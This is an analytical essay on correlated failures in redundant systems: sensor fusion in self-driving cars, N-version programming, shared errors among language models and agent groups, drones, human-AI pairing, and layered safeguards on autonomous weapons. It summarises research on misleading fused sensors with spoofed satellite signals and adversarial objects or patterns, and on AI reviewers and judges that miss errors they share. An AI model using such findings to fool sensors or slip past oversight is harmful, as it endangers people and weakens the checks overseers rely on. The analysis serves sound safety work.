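Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied a system that estimated a car's position from satellite signals, LiDAR and motion sensors. Engineers had generally expected the other sensors to protect such a system against false satellite signals. In tests on recordings from six real drives, false signals could push the estimate far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into a lane for oncoming traffic in at least 91.3%. The false signal could dominate the estimate when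 the other sensors were less certain.

During such an attack, the satellite receiver made the system worse than LiDAR and motion sensors alone, which false satellite signals cannot affect. Fusion may still have been harder to mislead than satellite positioning alone. The receiver also helps in normal conditions, for example by correcting the position where the road has few landmarks for the LiDAR. Whether to include it depends on how often someone will interfere with the signals.

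In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested the common assumption that an attacker would find it hard to mislead two kinds of sensor at once. They designed physical objects to evade a system that combines camera and LiDAR data, and succeeded in more than 90% of tests across several types of object. In simulations with an industrial driving system, the car hit the object every time. This was a common-mode failure, because one object defeated both sensors. Fusion was less robust than its designers had hoped, but there is no sign that the second sensor did harm, since an object that both overlook would probably have got past either one alone.

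*Fusion is Not Enough* (2024), by Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues, showed that an attacker may need to mislead only one sensor. The attack put a misleading pattern in the camera's view and left the LiDAR data intact. All six fused detectors tested became less accurate, and in one reported result a standard score for detection accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353. A detector using only LiDAR would have been unaffected, so adding the camera probably made the system worse while the pattern was in view. If a network has learned to rely on both sensors, correct data from one may not be enough to correct for false data from the other.

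In two of the three studies, the added sensor could make the system perform worse than the other sensors alone, but only while someone was deceiving that sensor. Voting among separate detectors might limit the damage from one deceived sensor, but it would not have helped against the objects that fooled both sensors.

### Bad weather and broken sensors

Sensor fusion has a much better record against fog, snow and equipment faults than against attackers who search for the worst input. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic and colleagues (2020) collected camera, LiDAR, radar and infrared data over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. They trained a network on clear-weather data only and designed it to rely more on whichever sensor was providing more information at the time. In fog and snow, it detected vehicles better than the single-sensor detectors they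 compared it with. They also found that existing fusion methods broke down when bad weather distorted some sensors more than others, so the benefit depended on how the network weighted the sensors.

Liang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, noted that many earlier detectors used LiDAR points to decide which parts of the camera image to examine. If the LiDAR failed, the detector produced nothing, even though the camera was working. A car with such a detector had two sensors but no redundancy against losing the LiDAR. Liang and colleagues redesigned the network so that it could detect objects from camera data alone. In simulated LiDAR faults, it scored 15.7 to 28.9 percentage points higher than the leading earlier methods.

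An armed force could discover the same dependence with a simple test: switching off each sensor in turn and checking what the system can still detect. The test would not show how the system behaves when a sensor keeps working but gives false readings. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024), a general survey of safety design for self-driving cars, recommends mixing cameras, radar and LiDAR because each has different weaknesses. It also warns that redundancy adds complexity and possible points of failure, but gives no measurements of either effect.

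### A learned driver with a simple verified backup

Another approach is to pair a neural network with a much simpler program whose behaviour engineers can formally verify. The network controls the system, and the simple program intervenes only if the network is about to do something unsafe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, developed this design, called Simplex, for control systems. It provides more diversity than pairing two neural networks, because the backup follows written rules instead of learning from the training data.

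In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a version for cars. The backup uses LiDAR and geometry to find obstacles, and brakes if the network misses one. Its designers can prove that it will detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. From this they calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time.

The researchers placed an obstacle in a simulated car's lane and made the network behave as if the road were empty. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the simple backup and in none with it. They then moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The car finished every run without the backup, but only one run in ten with it, because false alarms from the backup kept stopping the car.

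Bansal and colleagues reduced these by giving the backup the network's estimate of where the lanes were. The backup could then brake hard for obstacles in the car's own lane, slow down for those in the next lane and ignore the rest. The car finished 70% of the runs and still had no collisions. In a separate simulation, the backup sent its warnings to the software that planned the route, and the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop.

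This improvement makes the backup slightly less independent. Bansal and colleagues calculate that this doesn't change the risk if the network only misses an obstacle. If the network also gets the lanes wrong, the risk increases. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, and a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time unless the backup intervenes. Suppose also that the lane error misleads the linked backup half the time. When both errors occur, the chance of an accident is 20% with the original backup, 56% with the linked one and 92% with none. In this worst case, the linked backup still reduces the risk considerably, but only half as much as the original.

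How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent because neither the lane estimate nor the obstacle detection uses the other's output. But the same network produces both from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare could spoil both at once, and experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that even separately trained networks often fail on the same images. The lack of a direct connection is therefore weak evidence that the errors are statistically independent.

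The proof also assumes that obstacles do not move and that the sensors work. The network and the backup both use LiDAR, so a LiDAR fault could disable both. If those assumptions hold, though, the proof provides a guarantee that does not depend on testing billions of images, which is not possible by adding another neural network.

### From roads to weapons

The arithmetic of double counting applies to any sensor, including those on weapons. Military networks probably also tend to make errors together, as the car networks do, but not to the same degree. Armed forces have far fewer pictures of enemy vehicles than car makers have of pedestrians, so two military networks are more likely to have been trained on the same pictures.

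Car crash records are harder to apply to weapon systems. Cummings reports that possible false detections accounted for half of the driverless-car crashes in California in 2023, and missed detections for 10%. In a typical false-detection crash, the car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and another driver hit it from behind. These figures might suggest that systems with overlapping sensors tend to err towards false alarms, as expected under the "either" rule.

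The figures do not establish that. About 30% of crashes involving human drivers are also rear-end collisions. If the same were true of driverless cars' other crashes, false detections would explain about 29% of their crashes, not 50%, although that is still almost three times the share from missed detections. Extra sensors may not have caused the false detections either. Cummings notes that Teslas, which do not use LiDAR, also brake for obstacles that are not there. Nobody knows the exact cause, though shadows and low sun are possible contributors. Both would affect a camera more than a laser, so a second kind of sensor might have prevented some of these mistakes if the software had required the two to agree.

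Enemies in war routinely use decoys, camouflage and jamming, whereas few people try to deceive a passing car. The experiments with misled sensors are therefore a better guide to weapons than the good road results in fog and snow. However, the success rates in those experiments came from particular systems that the researchers could study closely, and an enemy might know much less about a weapon's software.

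When sensors disagree, a car can usually stop and a weapon searching for targets can hold fire, but a ship's defences may have only seconds before a missile hits. Driverless cars have remote operators who can interpret a confusing scene, but Cummings doubts that people could supervise weapons this way, because weapons move too fast.

The verified backup has a more basic limitation in weapons, which must usually establish what an object is and whose side it is on. Geometry can prove that something is in the road, which is often enough reason for a car to brake. But a rule about height and distance would not have distinguished the Black Hawks from Hinds in 1994, or the Tornado from a missile if its transponder was silent. A simple program could still enforce limits that do not depend on identification, such as a ban on firing outside a set area.

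Cummings argues that armed forces will not find such problems through simulation alone. Designers of driverless cars anticipated missed detections and planning errors, but the two largest categories of crash, those caused by false detections and by other people's unexpected actions, emerged only once the cars were on real streets. She recommends that governments build physical test ranges and share the results. Tests of fused sensors would have to record each sensor's output as well as the combined output, because the combined output alone cannot show whether two sensors were wrong at the same time.

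## Independent programs and redundant AI agents

In the image experiments, neural networks trained on separate sets of pictures still tended to misread the same images. Engineers had seen the same problem decades earlier in ordinary software. A backup computer running the same program gives no protection against a mistake in that program, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s, addresses this by having several teams write separate programs to one specification. The system then accepts the answer that most of the programs give.

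The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with the method again. Designers of AI agents (language models that plan and act through software tools) also hope that several agents will catch one another's mistakes. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the separately made programs or agents make different mistakes.

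### Twenty-seven programs and one launch decision

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with a weapons problem. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 points representing radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

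The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each of the 27 programs then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They ran the programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million cases represented about 20 years of operation with an unusual radar event every ten minutes.

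Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in the million cases. Given each program's failure rate, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times if their failures had been independent. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed each time too. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in 1,000 overall, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once.

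Some shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all faults affected two or more programs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that a vote among three of the programs failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for one program. If the programs had the same failure rates but failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million. Redundancy therefore made the system roughly 18 times more reliable, while the standard calculation predicted an improvement of more than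 600 times.

That average includes some bad combinations. If one of the six programs that never failed had voted with the two that failed together 323 times, the vote would have failed 323 times, so the program that never failed would have been safer alone. But engineers could not have identified it from the 200 acceptance tests, because all 27 programs passed them.

Knight and Leveson counted an error in any of 241 results as a failure, and all but one of those results were intermediate. The figures therefore don't show how often a program would have launched an interceptor by mistake or failed to launch one when it should have. But the final decision had only two possible answers, so any two programs that got it wrong on the same input would have given the same wrong answer.

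### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson's reply quotes them at length but gives only one side of the dispute. The critics called the experiment a small classroom project that lacked the strict development rules the method requires. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs passed acceptance testing.

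Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system can fail when programs fail on the same input, whether or not they contain the same fault. In their experiment, different mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had made both fail on the same input. They found no published evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed some algorithms exactly, which left the programmers less room to differ.

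A later NASA experiment supports Knight and Leveson's finding. It ran 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 cases. The programs' failures were not independent either, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that reached this conclusion. Redundancy again greatly reduced failures. Three programs voting together failed 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one program.

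The critics had a better argument about what should count as failure. Mark Joseph, another of the former students, pointed out that a wrong answer can win a majority vote only if the failed programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which view is more useful depends on whether the system has a safe state. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, but an interceptor defending a city has no such safe state.

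Knight and Leveson, whose programmers were students, limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. Later experiments have extended it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe the lack of independence as a robust result that experimenters have repeated for NASA, the nuclear industry and others. They write that using different programs together cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. That improvement is worth the extra work, but it is much smaller than engineers would expect from multiplying the failure rates of two reliable programs.

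### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Two NASA researchers had already explained how programs can fail together even if no programmer copies another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programs that people might write to one specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². For an input chosen at random, the chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs:

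average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the usual product for independent failures. The variance is the extra risk that arises because some inputs are harder than others. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails 0.5% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.005² of the time, or 25 times in a million. But a million inputs include 10,000 hard ones, and both programs fail on a quarter of those, or 2,500. The standard calculation therefore underestimates joint failures by a factor of 100, even when the programs are written independently.

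A majority vote doesn't help in this example, because on a hard input the majority is as likely to be wrong as right. The table shows how the result changes if a different share of programs fails on the hard inputs, which still make up 1% of all inputs. Figures other than percentages are failures per million inputs.

| Share of programs that fail on a hard input | One program | Three voting | Nine voting | Three voting, if independent |
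|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 280 | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 75 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 6,480 | 7,334 | 108 |

In the bottom row, adding voters makes the system worse because most programs are wrong on the hard inputs, so a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on them too. Eckhardt and Lee thought such a situation "perhaps highly unlikely". The missile-interceptor experiment's results are consistent with their view, since no test case caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail.

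Most carefully written software probably resembles the top row, where extra versions reduce the risk, but more slowly than a designer would expect. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee thought realistic, a system needed 17 versions to reach one failure in a billion, while the independence formula gave only five. They had to assume the distribution of hard inputs because nobody had measured it.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require.

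### Language models that share mistakes

The same mathematics applies to AI models, because some questions are hard for most of them. Another reason models fail alike is that their developers train them on much of the same internet text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. Across 349 models and 12,032 other questions, most of which had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did highly accurate models from different companies.

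Shared errors weaken any safeguard that compares two models and raises a warning if they disagree. When both models are wrong, the comparison would miss 60% of the errors, instead of the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. But 33% is probably too low a benchmark, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people answering independently would often choose the same one.

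Goel, Strüber and colleagues took account of another complication, which is that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two unrelated models are each 90% accurate, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), they started from an existing measure that counts only the agreement beyond this level:

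similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

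One pair of models can make more similar mistakes than another and still fail together less often. Two models that are each wrong on 40% of questions, independently of each other, are both wrong on 16%. Two better models that are each wrong on 10% cannot both be wrong on more than 10%, even if their mistakes coincide completely. The better pair is safer, but its second model may add almost no protection beyond the first.

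*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because good forecasters miss in the same direction. If three experts each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are wrong by 70 percentage points. Some models may also have seen some of the answers during training, which would distort the comparison. All three studies used short questions, so they give only indirect evidence about agents that carry out long tasks.

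Updating a model can also change which mistakes it shares with other safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues gave a neural network extra training in recognising cyberattacks, which raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But the network now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously got right. If another detector tended to misclassify those sessions too, the updated network would no longer correct its errors. Engineers would therefore have to retest the whole combination after each update, because the network could do better when tested alone while the combination did worse on some inputs.

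### Adding agents and votes

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups on six kinds of task, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in a game. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and type of group. To make the comparison fair, they gave each group the same tools and the same total computing as a single agent.

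Groups of agents did up to 81% better than a single agent on a financial task that they could divide into parts, with a central coordinator. They did up to 70% worse when isolated agents attempted planning in which each step depended on the one before, and every type of group did at least 39% worse on that task. These are relative changes, so a 70% loss would reduce a success rate of 50% to 15%. Groups also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

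Agents that divide up a task add capacity, like Blanken and Lepore's armoured divisions, but do not back one another up, so the 81% gain is weak evidence for redundancy. The losses fit Perrow's argument about complexity better. The agents had to use part of a fixed computing budget for coordination, and each had only the information the others sent it. A group in which each extra agent added its own computing power might have smaller losses.

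By the study's measure, the agents' errors multiplied by 17.2 when they worked independently and by 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work. The measure counts errors in intermediate steps, so these figures don't mean that the final answers were wrong 17 times as often.

A coordinator can itself become a weak point, like the vote counter in von Neumann's scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues built a model car that used one neural network to identify whether it was on a straight or a corner, then switched steering to a network trained for that part of the track. The steering predictions improved significantly, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong steering network.

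Voting works better on problems a model can solve in one step than on long tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite work in which five agents together scored 89% on short programming problems. If one agent makes a mistake, the others can outvote it. In a long task, an early mistake changes what the agent sees and does next, so by the time the agents vote, they may be dealing with different situations.

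A vote also loses value if the agents influence one another beforehand. If one agent persuades two others of a wrong answer, the three votes reflect only one judgement. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite research in which agents that debated a question did not reliably outperform a single model using simpler methods, such as answering several times and taking the most common answer. Engineers have to test whether a design meant to keep agents apart does so before treating them as independent checks.

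### Surviving losses in drone groups

The strongest argument for using many drones is that a mission can continue after some crash or get shot down. Suppose a reconnaissance mission needs six drones, and each has an 80% chance of surviving. If losses are independent, sending exactly six gives a 26% chance that all survive, while sending ten gives a 97% chance that at least six do. If there is also a 5% chance that jamming or bad weather will stop the whole group, the chance of success with ten drones falls to about 92%. Adding more drones of the same kind could never raise it above 95%.

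Adding drones helps less with identifying targets. Suppose all the drones in a group use the same neural network to identify vehicles. The network misidentifies 5% of ordinary vehicles, at random, because of passing conditions such as glare. But 2% of vehicles are of an unfamiliar type, such as a local ambulance design missing from the training pictures, and the network misidentifies 90% of these. A single drone therefore misidentifies 6.7% of all vehicles.

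If 21 drones vote on each vehicle, the random errors almost disappear, but the vote is still wrong about nearly all the unfamiliar vehicles, which make up 2% of the total. Voting removes more than two-thirds of the errors. The rest are hard to notice because about 19 of the 21 drones agree on them, nearly as many as the 20 that typically agree on a correct answer. An operator who judged certainty by the size of the majority would have little reason to doubt the vote about the ambulance.

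A different problem arises if any drone is allowed to attack on its own judgement. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target, and 50 drones see each vehicle. If their errors are independent, at least one drone will make the mistake for about 4.9% of vehicles, usually on its own. If they always err together, they will make it for only 0.1% of vehicles, but all 50 may then attack. The average number of mistaken decisions is the same in both cases. Shared software makes mistaken attacks rarer but larger, which could be worse if a large attack is more likely than a small one to start a wider war.

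Drones that look from different directions gain some diversity, as the experiment with five views of the same digit suggests. But they need radio links to vote, and an enemy can jam those. If the software treats a neighbouring drone's report as evidence, one drone's mistake can influence another's classification. A commander could use several drones so that any survivor can continue the search, without relying on their agreement to choose targets. No drone could fire without evidence from a different kind of source.

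### Agents that check other agents

In some designs, one agent produces a plan and another reviews it. The reviewer can stop only the mistakes it detects. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

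Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

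A misconception shared by two AI agents can greatly reduce safety. If a planning agent makes 100 dangerous mistakes and a reviewing agent catches 90% of them, ten get through. But if half of the mistakes come from a misconception that the reviewer shares, it catches none of those 50 and 45 of the others, so 55 get through. That is still much better than having no reviewer, but relying on the reviewer becomes dangerous if managers, expecting only ten mistakes to get through, have removed the person who would have caught some of the 55.

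### Combining human and AI checks

People and AI models often fail for different reasons, so pairing a person with a model may work better than pairing two similar models. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. People tire, concentrate so hard on one task that they overlook a nearby hazard, and get used to dangerous routines. A language model doesn't tire, so even a mediocre one may notice what a person has overlooked.

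In Radpour's main example, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI model misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both. If the person is tired and misses 50%, the same model would reduce that to 15%. Radpour also cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, which is better evidence than these calculations because it reflects how people used the advice.

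The calculation multiplies the two miss rates, a step that proved unreliable for separately written programs. If the errors had a correlation of 0.25, the person and the model would together miss about 10.6% of hazards instead of 6%, which is still little more than half of what the person would miss alone. The second check would add nothing only if the model missed every hazard that the person missed, or if the person became much less careful because of it. Radpour recognises the danger of people becoming less careful, and considers the combination most dangerous when they accept the model's mistakes without question.

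This argument also works unusually well in a laboratory, where a false alarm usually causes only a pause. In air defence, a false alarm can lead a crew to shoot down an airliner. Pairing an operator with an AI model is therefore a more promising way to prevent mistaken shots if either can block a shot and neither can fire alone. Suppose an operator would wrongly approve a shot at 2% of friendly aircraft, and the model, whose errors are independent of the operator's, blocks 70% of those shots. The crew would then fire at only 0.6% of friendly aircraft. But if the model also blocks 5% of shots at real missiles, and the crew cannot override it, one missile in 20 gets through for that reason alone.

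How operators and the model work together affects how different their errors remain. Operators who record their own judgement before they see the model's answer cannot simply copy it. They also need information that the model lacks, because an operator who looks at the same radar track may make the same mistake. An operator who can call the aircraft's home base, for example, may learn that the aircraft is due to return.

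## Layered safeguards around AI-enabled weapons

Pairing an operator with an AI model helps only if the operator checks the model's output. A whole series of human checks can lapse, as happened at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota on 29 August 2007. Airmen there loaded a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Six of the missiles carried nuclear warheads that should have been removed, and the people responsible for checking them did not look.

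### The checks skipped at Minot

The bomber carried its missiles on two pylons, one under each wing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups had to check the payload before take-off. Minot's crews had once used orange cones and several placards to tell nuclear missiles from the others. By August 2007 they relied on a single sheet of paper attached to the pylon.

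*Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, lists the missed checks. The crew that hauled the pylon to the aircraft did not inspect the missiles. Minot's control centre did not look up the pylon's status in its database. The navigator inspected only the missiles under the right wing, which were correctly disarmed. Only one of the two pylons was wrong, so checking one gave him an even chance of finding the error.

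The later checks did not catch the warheads because nobody at Minot carried them out on the left pylon. It is less clear why they were skipped. Each group may have trusted the others, or each may have got used to a shortcut that had never caused trouble. Either reason would make the lapses tend to happen together, so the four required checks would give far less protection than four independent ones.

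The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew to Barksdale the next morning. More than nine hours after it landed, Barksdale's munitions handlers followed the correct procedure and found the warheads. Their procedure was no better than the one Minot's crews should have followed, but they worked at another base and had not picked up Minot's habits.

### The layers around an autonomous weapon

The main American rules for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described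 the update as pending in July.

The table lists the layers in the 2023 text. The last column is an inference about what each layer probably shares with others in a typical design.

| Layer | What the directive requires | What it may share |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic trials, repeated after later changes, including changes caused by machine learning | Data used to train the model |
| Senior and legal review | Approval by senior officials before development and before fielding, with some exemptions; legal review | The test results, and a small pool of specialists |
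| Limits of area and time | The weapon must stop or ask an operator if it cannot stay within the commander's limits | Navigation equipment that also guides the weapon |
| Human approval | An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon | Sensors, model and display |
| Supervision | The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to step in before unacceptable damage occurs | The same display, and often the same operator |
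| Abort | Clear procedures for switching functions off | The operator and the radio link |
| Automated monitors | Means of detecting unintended behaviour | Sensors, software and perhaps the model |

Approval, supervision and abort may all depend on one person looking at one screen. Counting them as three safeguards would then repeat the mistake of counting one sensor report three times. If the screen shows an airliner as a missile, that person will probably approve the shot, notice nothing wrong while supervising it and see no reason to abort it.

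The limits of area and time are more independent, because they do not require the weapon to recognise anything. However, a limit of area depends on the weapon's navigation system. If that system is wrong by two kilometres, the program that enforces the boundary may use the same wrong position as the program that steers, though a timer would still work. The directive also forbids a semi-autonomous weapon from choosing new targets for itself if it loses contact with its operator, a rule that doesn't depend on the radio link.

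The safeguards vary by weapon. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not have to mean manual control. Commanders can exercise it by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon, without approving each shot. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for other weapons when the military need is urgent. The exemption covers the kind of air defence involved in the 2003 shootdowns, though such weapons still need testing and legal review.

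Which layers apply also depends on definitions. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, if a program recommends a target and a person then fires an ordinary missile, reviewers might examine only the missile and not the program the person relied on.

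NATO's rules are more general. Its 2021 AI strategy set six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is similar to the American rules on supervision and abort, since it calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not prescribe a senior review or say when to repeat tests, so the number of layers depends on each member state. Neither the NATO principles nor the American directive requires designers to measure how often two layers would fail together.

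### How a safeguard reduces other checking

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to a general safety standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard ranks ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and only then rely on procedures and training. Human approval is mostly a procedure, so it belongs near the bottom of this list, although officials often mention it first.

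Software gets separate treatment because engineers can seldom calculate how likely it is to fail. Instead of a probability, they use a control category, which describes how much the software can do before something else intervenes:

- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can intervene in time.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also covers displays that tell an operator to act at once to prevent an accident.
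- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that something or someone else must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover every hazardous condition. Software that informs critical decisions also belongs here if it has similar backups.
- Category 4, influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 5: the software has no effect on safety.

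Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. A lower number means more checking.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. At index 4 they must run only safety-specific tests, and at index 5 neither the analysis nor the safety tests are required.

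If a program that identifies aircraft for an anti-aircraft gun makes a mistake, it could kill an aircrew, so the severity is catastrophic. If the gun fires before anyone can react, the program is in category 1 and gets index 1. Adding a supervisor with time to stop the gun moves the program to category 2, but the index stays at 1, so at this severity the first safeguard doesn't relax the requirements. If the designers also require an operator to approve each shot and add independent ways of recognising friendly aircraft, the program moves to category 3 and index 2, and nobody has to analyse its code. A successful argument that the program merely informs the operator would move it to category 4 and index 3, but that would be hard to justify when the program's advice determines whether the operator shoots.

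The relaxation is reasonable when the safeguards really are independent, and the standard uses that word. An operator who sees only the program's own label for the aircraft is not an independent safeguard. But whoever classifies the software must decide whether the operator is independent before the software goes into service, and deciding that the operator is independent saves work.

Suppose that a fully analysed program makes 10 dangerous mistakes, and that a less thoroughly checked version makes 20 over the same period. With an operator who stops 90% of mistakes, the second version causes two accidents. If the operator stops 40%, because most of the operator's evidence comes from the program, it causes 12. The fully analysed program would cause 10 accidents with no operator and six with the same weak operator. In this example, the operator has to stop more than half of the second version's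 mistakes for it to cause fewer accidents than the fully analysed program would with no operator.

For neural networks, the lost code analysis may matter less than it seems. An engineer can read the code that runs a network without learning much about what it will classify as a missile, because that depends on numbers set during training. Requirements, training data and tests matter more. Code analysis remains valuable for the ordinary software around the network, such as the program that carries out a cease-fire order.

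The standard has changed little since 2012. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists Revision E with Change 1 as the current edition, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the standard to 27 September 2023. Slides from 2024 by NDIA, an American defence industry association, report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard. Revision F would follow if the responsible bodies approved.

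### Human approval as a backup

Automation bias, which also affected the Patriot crews of 2003, partly determines whether a person can correct a weapon's software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a test for this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

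In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

People with moderate experience and knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least AI background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often. These figures alone don't measure bias, because someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the AI properly. The participants were members of the public, although Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently.

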